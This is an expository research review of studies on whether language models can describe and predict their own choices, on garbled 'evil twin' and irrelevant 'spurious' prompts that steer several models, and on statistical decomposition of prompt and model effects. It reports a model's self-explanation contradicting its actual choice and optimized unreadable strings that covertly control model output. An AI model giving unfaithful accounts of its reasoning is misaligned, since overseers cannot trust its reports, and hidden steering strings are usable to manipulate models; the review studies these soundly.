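Each model predicts itself better than the other model does, by an average of 0.051 once differences in general skill cancel out, as in the crossed comparison of writers. The table is labelled as flip-rate skill but probably covers the whole benchmark. Both own-model figures equal the trained models' averages over the study's nine tasks, whereas their skill on the flip-rate task alone was close to zero (−0.025 and 0.006).

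Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but this is limited evidence against self-knowledge, because a generally better predictor could beat Llama even if Llama had some private information about itself. Before training, Qwen's average skill on the nine tasks was 0.108 and Llama's was −0.007. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the result hard to interpret. It would help to compare Qwen's lead over Llama on each model's behaviour, because a smaller lead on Llama's behaviour would suggest that models have an advantage in predicting themselves.

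Other experiments have also had mixed results on whether models describe themselves better than other models do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained the same two models on identical evidence about each target, and the other model did as well as the target itself. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), on average, models without special training estimated their own output distributions better than other models did (*p* = 0.021). *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explain their own internal computations better than other models do, even when the other models are more capable.

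Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that had made the same decision, even when that model was stronger.

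This is consistent with the null result for self-descriptions, because the task is much narrower. The second patient differs from the first in at most two features, so an explanation that mentions the patient's age can be enough. A general self-description has to cover 110 questions that its author hasn't seen.

### Why a description might not transfer

A model's description of its own behavior may be false. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, and its explanation was that it avoided active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, contrary to that explanation. Across models, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

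When a model was given its own self-description, its fidelity fell from 0.979 to 0.918. A true description should leave the model's choices unchanged, but this drop doesn't show that the description is false, because another model's self-description lowered fidelity almost as much, to 0.926. Unrelated prose of the same length lowered it less, to between 0.943 and 0.954. The loss may therefore come from reading any first-person text about an AI's character.

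A description can also be true but too general. "I care about human welfare" doesn't settle whether a country should help its own poorest citizens first or send aid wherever the need is greatest. Longer descriptions didn't help, and 2,000 words of general values could still leave most of the questions open.

To test whether readers could use a general description at all, the researchers gave models preferences that were easy to describe. They wrote three policies of about 150 words each: one cautious, one adventurous and one strictly impartial. A model following one of these policies then described itself, and other models read the description. These self-descriptions raised fidelity by 0.185, nearly as much as the policies themselves did (0.198). With the same readers and questions, ordinary self-descriptions lowered it by 0.010.

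Readers had more room to improve on the assigned preferences, where they started at about 0.68 instead of 0.86. The policies also cover many of the topics in the questions, including AI oversight, culture and moral concern for animals, which an ordinary self-description may not mention. But knowing the topics wasn't enough to raise fidelity. When authors described themselves from a record of their choices on half of the questions, readers' fidelity on the other half fell by 0.031.

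Even seeing 50 to 57 of an author's actual choices didn't help readers, whose scores on the remaining questions changed by −0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.041 to +0.024). An earlier version of this test produced much larger losses, partly because every example listed the chosen option first. In that version, readers picked the first option 62.7% of the time, up from 49.5%.

If dozens of real choices reveal so little about the rest, the differences between these models may be mostly specific to individual questions, in which case no short summary could convey them. A paragraph can convey the choices that a policy creates because they follow from a few principles.

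Finally, the description may be accurate but the reader can't act on it. Gemma 4 31B wrote descriptions that tell the reader to say it has no preferences. When Gemma executed its own 500-word version, only 163 of 440 replies contained a usable choice. The description may fairly describe how Gemma talks about itself, but it doesn't help the reader choose between two options.

*The Quine Test* also asks readers which option "YOU prefer", so a reader's own trained preferences compete with the description. Asking the reader to predict the author's choice would avoid this, though it might not improve the score. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told readers to simulate a classifier, the readers' agreement with the classifier generally fell.

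A prediction test could still help separate the causes of a low score if readers could also answer that the description doesn't settle the question. If they often gave that answer, it would mean the description is too coarse, while confident wrong predictions would suggest that it is false. If readers predicted the author's choices correctly but still chose differently themselves, the problem would be that they have trouble acting on the description.

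## Unintelligible and irrelevant prompts that work on several models

The self-descriptions in *The Quine Test* are easy to read, but they didn't help other models make the same choices as the models that wrote them. In contrast, some prompts that look like corrupted text, or are about lighthouse keepers or coloured tiles, still get good answers, sometimes from models that weren't used in the search for them. A prompt that looks empty may still contain information about the task, so its success on many models doesn't prove that such success is independent of content.

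### Searching for an evil twin

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for token strings that make a model behave as it does with an ordinary prompt. They call such a string an evil twin because it has the same effect as the original prompt but people can't read it.

Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, first generated 100 responses to the original prompt. The search then looked for the string that would make those same responses most probable. For responses $d_1, \dots, d_n$, it seeks

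$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

Statisticians call this a maximum-likelihood estimate. It also minimizes an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original prompt $p^*$ and the string $p$,

$$D(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

because the first term doesn't depend on *p*. The divergence is zero when both prompts make every response equally probable. It compares only the model's outputs, so the meaning of the two prompts doesn't enter into it.

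The search algorithm resembles AutoPrompt's. It produced better results with a warm start, in which it began from a prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from the 100 responses.

One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4's guess was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. If the logarithms are natural, a typical response to the original prompt is about 40 times less probable with the garbled string than with the original, and about 270 million times less probable with the readable question. These factors are large because small differences at each token multiply over a whole response. Across 100 prompts, the warm-start strings were closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses about 92% of the time.

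### Results on other models

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 warm-start strings to Vicuna-7B and 13 other models. GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 (didn't answer the original prompt at all) to 3 (answered it faithfully).

| Executor | Rated 1 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 7 | 71 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 5 | 71 |
| mistral-small | 21 | 67 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 7 | 64 |
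| Llama2-13b-chat | 8 | 64 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 54 |
| mistral-medium | 16 | 54 |
| mistral-tiny | 24 | 53 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 28 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 36 |

More than half of the strings got the top rating on 12 of the 13 other models. Melamed and colleagues don't give ratings for the original prompts or for GPT-4's readable guesses, so we can't tell whether the search helped or hurt on these models.

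The rating is also much less strict than the divergence, because a response can answer the question about soil without resembling anything Vicuna would have written. The table therefore shows that other models could often work out the request, but not that the strings had nearly the same effect on those models as the original prompts.

### Words that survive the search

The string about soil contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". It preserves more of the request than GPT-4's fluent guess, which omits the number. For "Give 5 examples of common family values", the search produced a string that includes "Five examples ofecommon family valuesily". For a question about a quotation, the string is nearly the same as GPT-4's readable guess.

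The warm start may have supplied some of these words, but searches that began from arbitrary tokens found keywords too. One string for comparing active and regular listening contains "differences", "active" and "usual" among fragments of other languages. Losing the keywords can make the divergence much higher. For the question about the quotation, the divergence is 1.2 when the string keeps the quotation, but 36.8 for the string from an arbitrary start, which kept little more than the word "phrase".

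These strings are hard to read, but many have some meaning. A patient reader with a dictionary could work out the instructions in several of them.

Melamed and colleagues considered whether only a few keywords in the garbled strings might affect the output. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for an unknown token. This generally changed the output more for the garbled strings than for the original prompts, which they take as evidence against the idea.

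The test shows that the odd tokens affect the output of the model used in the search. But ordinary sentences contain redundant words, so removing "the" from "Describe the star formation process" should change little. The odd tokens may also affect the length or style of a response while the keywords determine its subject. Sending only "aerate soil two ways" to the other 13 models would test the keywords more directly. If those four words received about the same ratings as the full string, the keywords would explain the transfer.

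### Shared training data

Models might also respond alike to unreadable text because they learned from much of the same data. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) suggest this in *Unnatural language processing*, after comparing how two OPT models process different kinds of prompts. The models had to complete facts, as in the experiments of Rakotonirina and colleagues. On the larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, hand-written prompts averaged 28.8% accuracy and AutoPrompt strings 46.1%.

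They recorded which units in the model's feed-forward layers became active, since earlier research had linked these units to stored facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. The units typical of hand-written prompts tended to respond to ordinary words, whereas those typical of machine-made prompts responded more to code, punctuation and unusual characters. For the larger model, this last comparison rests on only six units for hand-written prompts and four for AutoPrompt strings.

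Kervadec and colleagues propose that different models develop similar pathways for unnatural text because they share both the Transformer architecture and some of their web data. To test this, they ran the AutoPrompt search on three untrained copies of the larger model. The resulting strings scored 0% in nearly every case, so the architecture alone is not enough. The test doesn't show that two models need the same training data, because any large body of text might produce the same pathways.

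Different activations also don't imply that a string has no content. A question in Hungarian would probably activate different units from the same question in English. Running correct prompts in other languages would show how much activations can differ for the same content. One AutoPrompt string for finding the continent of a place includes "Antarctica", a fairly direct hint.

A second experiment by Melamed and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of training data. It used the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. For each of seven sizes, Melamed and colleagues started from arbitrary tokens, searched for twins of 100 sentences, and measured the divergence on the other six.

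| Size used in the search | Divergence on 70M | Divergence on 410M | Divergence on 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 13.3 | 22.9 | 28.5 |
| 410M | 16.7 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| 6.9B | 18.0 | 20.9 | 19.7 |

The paper concludes that strings from larger models transfer very well to smaller ones, and the 6.9B strings have a lower divergence on the 70M model than on the 6.9B model. But the strings found on the 70M model have an even lower divergence there, 13.3. On each of the seven sizes, the strings with the lowest divergence were found by searching on that size, so part of the effect is specific to one model even when the training data is identical.

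Transfer between Pythia models doesn't show that shared data is the cause either, since these models also share an architecture and a tokenizer. A better experiment would be to train models of the same design on separate halves of a corpus. If strings transferred between two models trained on the same half but not between models trained on different halves, shared data would be the likely cause. The strings would need to contain no recognizable words, because a model's ability to use real words also depends on its training data. For example, a model has to have seen Hungarian to make use of "két".

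### Irrelevant templates and familiar answer words

A prompt can also be readable but irrelevant to the task. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Instructive templates describe this task, while misleading ones describe a different task, such as deciding whether the text is sports news. Irrelevant templates insert an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as one about overboiling bonito flakes. Null templates add no text.

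They fine-tuned most of the models on up to 256 labelled examples and put 16 examples in the prompt for GPT-3. Models learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, but much more slowly with null templates. Misleading templates gave mixed results. T0, an instruction-tuned model, learned as well with moderately misleading templates as with instructive ones, but its 3-billion-parameter version did worse with extremely misleading ones.

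This experiment tests how much a description helps a model that also has examples, which already show what the task is. The answer words supply more information. With the same instructive template and 32 examples, a small model called ALBERT was 22.2 points more accurate when "yes" meant that the sentence followed than when "no" did. An irrelevant template with yes-or-no answers often led to faster learning than an instructive one with "cat" and "dog" as the answers.

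Without examples, only the instruction-tuned models did much better than chance. T0++, the one trained on the most datasets, reached 78% when asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had answered the grammar question literally, it would have scored 52.7%. It also reached 72% with a remark about the inflections of Middle English. T0++ wasn't trained on this task, but it was trained on many others, and two sentences followed by a yes-or-no choice may have been enough to indicate which task was intended.

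Webson and Pavlick did find some improvement in T0++, the only model whose scores without examples distinguished instructive templates from every other category. Farajidizaji and Raina told more recent models to answer incorrectly, and the largest usually complied while the smallest mostly ignored the instruction. That result doesn't establish how models behave when the prompt gives no definite instruction about the task.

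### Spurious prompts

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for irrelevant prompts that work on current instruction-tuned models. Qwen3.5-27B first wrote 24 system prompts meant to be unrelated to the task. For school mathematics problems, for instance, it could not use words about numbers or calculation, and a filter rejected any prompt that contained a forbidden word. For three rounds, the search scored the remaining prompts by accuracy, kept the best five and had Qwen write 24 variations. The finalists were then compared on a separate validation set to choose among them.

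The comparison included PromptWizard, an optimizer that uses information about the task, and seven general prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

| Executor | Best general prompt (%) | PromptWizard (%) | Spurious prompts (%) | One spurious prompt for all benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
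| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

Only the two larger models gained over the best general prompt. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 83.1% to 92.0% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 41.9% to 67.1% on MMLU-Pro (exam questions). It gained nothing on OpenBookQA, where it already scored 95.8%.

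Qwen3.5-27B also wrote the prompts, which might have given it an advantage in executing them. When a 4B model wrote them instead, GSM8K scores fell by 12.7 points on Qwen3.5-27B and by 14.7 points on OLMo. Since OLMo's score fell slightly more, the larger model probably wrote prompts that were better for both models.

#### What the prompts ask for

Many of these prompts describe the answer format indirectly. For GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the prompt selected for Qwen3.5-27B is about four coloured tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot. The model must finish with that tile's letter. A reader who saw this prompt next to a question with four options would understand it as an instruction to choose the right one.

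Batorski and colleagues checked whether the prompts contained hidden task descriptions. They used average vectors from inside a model to compare each prompt with a description of its benchmark. The spurious prompts resembled the descriptions about as little as random text did. This measure might detect a shared subject, but it would easily miss a prompt that described multiple choice through a metaphor.

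The prompts also require a final line with the answer, and often a brief response with no explanation. The prompt that worked best for Qwen3.5-27B across all benchmarks is just an instruction to leave out introductions, context and justification. This ordinary style instruction could help with almost any test that has short answers.

Batorski and colleagues capped every response at 256 tokens, which gave short responses an unusual advantage. A model that reasons step by step can easily reach that limit before it gives an answer, and its response is then marked wrong. With the general prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored at most 34% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, which seems low enough to suspect that many responses were cut short. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether the gain from the spurious prompts persists, as would comparing them with "Answer briefly and end with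 the final answer."

The required last line can't fully explain why these prompts work. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored near chance when the prompt contained only this line, and the full prompt scored higher than any version with a part missing. But the scores are consistent with a test of only 50 questions, in which each question would be worth two points.

#### Gibberish

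Batorski and colleagues also had Qwen write prompts in which most of the tokens were meaningless. On GPQA, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 54.4% for the readable spurious prompts and 41.1% for the best general prompt. But the gibberish contains English fragments. One example includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "One char", and ends with an instruction to give only the option letter.

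The gains on the other models are doubtful. The paper's gibberish comparison lists 25.6% as the best score for a general prompt on OLMo, but its main results include a general prompt that scored 34.4%. Gibberish scored 35.6%, which is higher than 34.4% by about one question. On the two small models, gibberish scored below the best general prompt.

Gibberish was much less effective than readable prompts at producing a specific behaviour. Readable spurious prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on an average of 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 56.7% for the gibberish versions. One of the readable prompts describes a cave in which only the first breath forms a visible cloud. A few fragments can be enough to request a short answer, but getting a model to choose a particular option seems to require text that indicates which one.

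#### Selection and transfer

The search chose from up to 96 candidates, so the winner's score on the search questions would partly reflect luck. Batorski and colleagues remove this bias by testing the winner on separate questions, and they report averages over three runs. They don't report the accuracy of rejected candidates, or of random unrelated prompts with the same closing line. If these did nearly as well, the search would have contributed little, and the shared style instructions would explain most of the gain.

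The transfer test ran the prompts selected for OLMo on the two smallest models. On OLMo, these prompts had outscored the step-by-step prompt by 12.6 points on GSM8K, 9.7 on MATH500 and 9.5 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Benchmark | Executor | Step-by-step prompt (%) | OLMo's spurious prompt (%) | Own spurious prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.7 | 37.8 | 53.2 |
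| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.7 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 20.0 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0 | 15.3 | 20.7 |
| MedQA | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.3 | 38.0 | 40.2 |
| MedQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0 | 38.4 | 40.4 |

OLMo's prompts beat the step-by-step prompt in only one of the six cases. Batorski and colleagues conclude that the effects are specific to a particular model and benchmark. But the small models gained little or nothing even from their own spurious prompts, so there was hardly any benefit that could transfer. Qwen3.5-27B, the only other model with a large gain, wasn't part of this test.

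A prompt may also fail on another benchmark because it asks for the wrong answer format. OLMo scored 14.2% on GSM8K with its MedQA prompt, probably because that prompt asks for an option letter and GSM8K requires a number. The prompts selected on all the benchmarks together allow either format, and on Qwen3.5-27B one such prompt did as well as seven separate ones. Batorski and colleagues suggest that this prompt may induce a general way of responding.

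### Telling the explanations apart

Explanations based on leftover keywords, shared training data and a change in response style lead to different predictions. The table shows what to expect if only one of them applies.

| Test | Leftover keywords | Shared training data | Response style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the recognizable words about the task | Still works | Fails | Fails |
| Use the prompt for an unrelated task with the same answer format | Fails | Depends on the string | Still works |
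| Run it on a model trained on separate text in the same languages | Still works | Fails | Still works |
| Replace it with a plain request for the same length and format | Fails | Fails | Still works |

Leftover keywords seem to be the most likely explanation for evil twins, because the strings are about particular subjects and often name them. For spurious prompts, response style is more likely, since one prompt can help with both mathematics and medicine. Neither study included the tests in the first and last rows, although both would take little effort. The explanation in the third row is the hardest to test with commercial models, because their developers rarely disclose enough about the training data to show that it doesn't overlap.

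A string may also work on two models for different reasons. Vicuna's output might depend on the odd tokens in the string about soil, since the search chose them for their effect on Vicuna, while Gemini's might depend only on "aerate soil" and "ways". Deleting the odd tokens would then change Vicuna's output much more than Gemini's.

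## Splitting a score into description, executor and interaction effects

We can't tell from a single score whether a text like the garbled string about soil worked because of its content or because of how one model reacts to it. It helps to score several descriptions on several executors. Some descriptions will do well with every executor, some executors will do well with any description, and some pairings will do better or worse than we would expect from either one alone. Statisticians separate these effects with an additive model.

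### The additive model

For description *d* and executor *e*, the model is

$$s(d,e) = \mu + \alpha_d + \beta_e + \gamma_{de} + \varepsilon_{de}$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average of every score in the table. The description effect $\alpha_d$ is how far a description's average over all executors lies above or below the grand mean. The executor effect $\beta_e$ is how far an executor's average over all descriptions lies above or below it. These three numbers add up to the score we would expect if each description changed every executor's score by the same amount. The interaction effect $\gamma_{de}$ is how far a particular pairing of description and executor departs from that expected score. The noise $\varepsilon_{de}$ comes from which inputs happened to be in the test and how the executor happened to answer them.

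In this invented example, description A is precise, B is vague, and C is the result of a search that selected candidates by their scores on executor 1.

| Description | Executor 1 | Executor 2 | Executor 3 | Mean | Description effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (precise) | 90 | 80 | 55 | 75 | +15 |
| B (vague) | 84 | 55 | 23 | 54 | −6 |
| C (tuned to executor 1) | 96 | 45 | 12 | 51 | −9 |
| Mean | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | |
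| Executor effect | +30 | 0 | −30 | | |

The expected score for C on executor 1 is 60 − 9 + 30 = 81. Its actual score is 96, so its interaction effect there is +15, ignoring noise for now. The same subtraction gives the other eight interaction effects.

| Interaction effect | Executor 1 | Executor 2 | Executor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (precise) | −15 | +5 | +10 |
| B (vague) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| C (tuned to executor 1) | +15 | −6 | −9 |

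Description C scores 6 points higher than A on executor 1, but A scores 24 points higher on average across executors. C is therefore the better choice for an engineer who will only use executor 1, and A is better for anyone who expects to change models.

We can compare the sizes of the effects by squaring each one and adding up the squares over the nine cells. Executors account for 76% of the total, descriptions for 14% and interactions for 10%. The scores in this table therefore vary much more with the executor than with the description. The descriptions can still be compared fairly as long as they all run on the same executors.

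These effects don't correspond one-to-one with the causes of a score. An executor's ability and its prior both contribute to $\beta_e$. An extra row with no description would show how well each executor does unprompted. The prior also affects the interactions, because an executor relies on it more when the description is vague than when it is precise. $\alpha_d$ includes both a description's content and anything else about it that suits these executors in general, such as a clear request for the right answer format.

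### How many executors an average needs

A's lead might depend on which three executors were in the test. Generalizability theory estimates how well an average like this would generalize to other executors. Psychologists use it to decide how many raters and test items a study needs, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies it to language models. The method estimates the variance of each effect from a pilot table, then projects how precise a larger or smaller design would be.

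For a description's average over *n* executors, the reliability is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_d}{\sigma^2_d + \sigma^2_{de}/n}$$

where $\sigma^2_d$ is the variance of the description effects and $\sigma^2_{de}$ is the variance of the interactions, with noise included. The result is roughly the correlation we should expect between the descriptions' averages on two separate groups of *n* executors.

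In the example, dividing the interactions' sum of squares, 694, by their four degrees of freedom gives $\sigma^2_{de} \approx 174$. Dividing the descriptions' sum of squares, 1,026, by their two degrees of freedom gives 513, but part of this comes from interactions that didn't average out over only three executors. Subtracting 174 and dividing by three, the number of executors, gives $\sigma^2_d \approx 113$. The interaction variance is therefore larger than the description variance, although the interactions have a smaller share of the sum of squares.

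The estimated reliability is 0.39 with one executor, 0.66 with three and 0.87 with ten. These estimates are very rough because the table is small. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the three-executor estimate runs from 0 to 0.99. A useful pilot would need many more descriptions as well as more executors.

### Telling interaction from noise

The table has only one score per pairing, so we can't tell from it how much of the 174 is noise. If each score came from its own sample of 100 inputs, a score of *p* would have a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/100. This averages about 16 squared percentage points over the nine cells, so most of the 174 would be real interaction. With ten inputs per score, the average sampling variance would be about 161, and C's apparent fit with executor 1 could easily be luck.

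*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about averages in general. If a decomposition treats each cell's average as exact, it counts the sampling noise in that average as a real effect. Fitting a mixed-effects model to the individual answers corrects this by estimating the noise separately and pulling poorly measured averages towards the overall mean.

Repeated runs and additional inputs measure different kinds of noise. Running the same inputs again shows how much an executor's answers vary by chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per cell because a single run leaves the highest-order interaction mixed with the residual noise. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had only one run, so they treat their estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper bound.

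But repeated runs can't show whether a result depends on the particular inputs, which was also a problem in the chess benchmark. To check this, an evaluator needs the individual answers to many inputs. Using the same inputs in every cell also helps, because a hard input then lowers all the scores together. However, the simple formula for sampling variance no longer applies when cells share inputs.

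Once the noise is small, adding inputs raises reliability only slightly. If each score in the example came from 100 inputs, using unlimited inputs with one executor would raise reliability only from 0.39 to 0.42. Adding two executors instead would raise it to 0.66.

Messing found that more data can be misleading. In one test, language models judged pairs of chatbot answers, and the aim was to estimate the average verdict across three judges and five wordings of the judging prompt. With 2,000 pairs, a nominal 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording contained that average only 78% of the time, because the additional pairs had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording.

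### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

In the additive model, A's score on executor 1 is 60 + 15 + 30 = 105%. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so this ceiling accounts for at least five points of A's −15 interaction.

Ceilings and floors can create an interaction where none would otherwise appear. One way to check for this is to repeat the analysis on the logit scale, which replaces each proportion *p* with

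$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit scale has no upper or lower limit, so it spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. Suppose a better description adds one logit to every executor's score. An executor at 50% rises by 23 points to 73%, while an executor at 95% rises by 3 points to 98%. The description and executor therefore have a large interaction in percentage points but none in logits.

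In the invented table, the interaction survives the change of scale.

| Quantity | Percentage points | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Executor share of sum of squares | 76% | 77% |
| Description share | 14% | 9% |
| Interaction share | 10% | 14% |
| Reliability with three executors | 0.66 | 0.23 |

C's success on executor 1 counts for more in logits, because going from 90% to 96% cuts the error rate by more than half. A is best overall on both scales, but in logits C's average overtakes B's and the reliability falls by about two thirds.

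Messing found that the choice of scale mattered less on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. All effects involving prompts together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score on the raw scale and 6.1% on the logit scale.

Which scale is better depends on the question. Percentage points suit an engineer who pays for each wrong answer, while logits are often fairer for judging whether a description helps two executors of different ability equally. But the logit is undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, so the analysis has to use the counts of right and wrong answers. Even then, scores at these limits tell us little about how far apart two descriptions are.

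Floors and ceilings can also create false agreement. If two executors score zero with every description, they would seem to agree perfectly, but their scores can't show any difference between the descriptions. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes making this kind of mistake repeatedly, including once counting two results at the floor as agreement. The paper recommends checking that a score can both rise and fall before testing which way it moves.

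### Interactions that change the winner

An interaction matters most when it reverses a ranking. A beats B by 6, 25 and 32 points on the three executors, so testing on any one of them would identify the better description. C beats B by 12 points on executor 1 but loses by 10 and 11 on the others. The size of the interaction doesn't show which pair's ranking reverses. When each pair is analyzed separately, the interaction sum of squares is 181 for A and B and 169 for B and C. An evaluator should therefore report how the descriptions rank on each executor as well as the variances.

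Reversals do occur with real prompts. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that a prompt full of constraints helped GPT-4o but harmed GPT-5. Its explanation is that the constraints stop GPT-4o from making common-sense mistakes but override GPT-5's better judgement. Romanou and colleagues tested changes that keep a question's meaning, and found opposite weaknesses in two models. On average over six benchmarks, the worst kind of padding with extra characters cost Llama-3.1-8B 21.6 points and GPT-5 only 0.8. The worst paraphrase cost GPT-5 5.7 points and Llama nothing. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.)

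If the explanation for GPT-5 is right, part of an interaction may follow from the executor's general strength. We can estimate that part by giving each description a slope $\lambda_d$:

$$\gamma_{de} = \lambda_d\,\beta_e + \text{remainder}$$

A positive slope means that a description benefits more from a strong executor than the average description. In the invented table, the slopes are −0.42 for A, +0.02 for B and +0.40 for C, and they account for 87% of the interaction. C may therefore suit strong executors in general, rather than executor 1 in particular, even though executor 1 was used to select it. Results from three executors can't distinguish these explanations, but adding another executor as strong as executor 1 could. If C did equally well with that executor, its advantage would not be specific to executor 1.

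Explanations based on a few models often fail when more models are tested. Vera Zúñiga measured how a short prefix changes a model's tendency to get stuck repeating a single token, a measure with no right or wrong answers. The same nine-token prefix made this tendency almost universal in two models and nearly eliminated it in four others. Five explanations based on the text or the type of model each failed on a larger sample of models or texts.

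### The fixed-effect fallacy

A researcher who treats a result from one executor as a property of the description commits the fixed-effect fallacy, the error of generalizing from a few tested examples to all examples without allowing for how much they vary. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) traces the idea to work on language experiments by Coleman in 1964 and Clark in 1973.

Coleman imagined two researchers who disagree about whether people handle nouns or verbs better, when there is no difference. Each picks a fixed list of nouns and verbs and tests many people on it. One list happens to have easier nouns and the other easier verbs, so both researchers get statistically significant results in opposite directions. Testing more people makes them more certain but doesn't correct the error, which comes from the choice of words.

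Ball and colleagues found the same problem when they asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appears in a list of 20 words, using 500 lists. GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list. It was right 76.2% of the time when the list came first. Replacing the two words in the lists with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered the 48.2% to 29.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 lists is about four points, so an interval calculated from one version would exclude the results of the other two.

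For task descriptions, the corresponding mistake is to test C on 10,000 inputs with executor 1 and conclude that C is the best description. The reliability formula addresses this by treating executors as a random sample. But evaluators nearly always pick executors by hand, because they are popular, cheap or already available, and nobody has a list of all possible executors to sample from.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat the model as a fixed or random factor. Messing treats prompts as random but models as fixed, because people choose their models deliberately and usually don't want to generalize to others. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) also recommends treating the model as fixed, on the grounds that differences between models are systematic. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, treat their seven models as a sample from all the models people might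 use, but acknowledge that they didn't draw the models at random and may have underestimated the variation.

The choice greatly affects the reliability in the invented example. If the question is which description is best on average over these three executors, the interactions are part of the answer and noise is the only source of error. The reliability is then about 0.97 with 100 separate inputs per score. If the question is which description would do best on other executors like these, the reliability is 0.66. The engineer may be satisfied with a result that covers only these three executors if no others are in use.

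An auditor interested in a description's content needs a claim about competent readers in general, and even a random sample of models might not represent those readers. Reiter and colleagues compared models with people who had labelled the same tweets. Asking for two judgements together reduced people's share of "offensive" labels by 6.0 points but increased the models' share by 2.7 points. Choosing executors that make generalization more plausible is part of designing the panel.

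### What recent studies have measured

Several studies from 2026 estimate these components for prompts and models. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They ran ten prompts 100 times on each model, counted the ideas, and used an automated system to rate their originality. Their statistical model has the same terms as the one above, and the repeated runs provide a separate estimate of noise.

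In Messing's safety test, three models judged 141 chatbot responses, using five wordings of the judging prompt and up to eight repetitions. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated maths lessons from transcripts, using several types of prompt. Hardy and Kim analysed the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students had learned.

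| Measure | Prompt (%) | Model (%) | Prompt–model interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (Haase and colleagues) | 36.4 | 40.9 | 12.1 |
| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 4.2 | 51.3 | 10.8 |
| Safety verdicts (Messing) | under 0.5 | 43.8 | 12.4 |
| Error in lesson ratings (Hardy and Kim) | 2 | 7 | 2 |

(The 10.8% is what remains after subtracting the other published shares, including noise.)

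The rows aren't directly comparable. Haase and colleagues divide the variance of single responses, whereas Messing divides the variance of an average over many items, which makes item-level noise look small. Hardy and Kim's estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0% to 58% for the prompt share.

The safety verdicts show why the interaction needs its own term. Changing the wording had almost no effect on average, but it shifted the three judges' verdicts in different directions. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that wording didn't matter.

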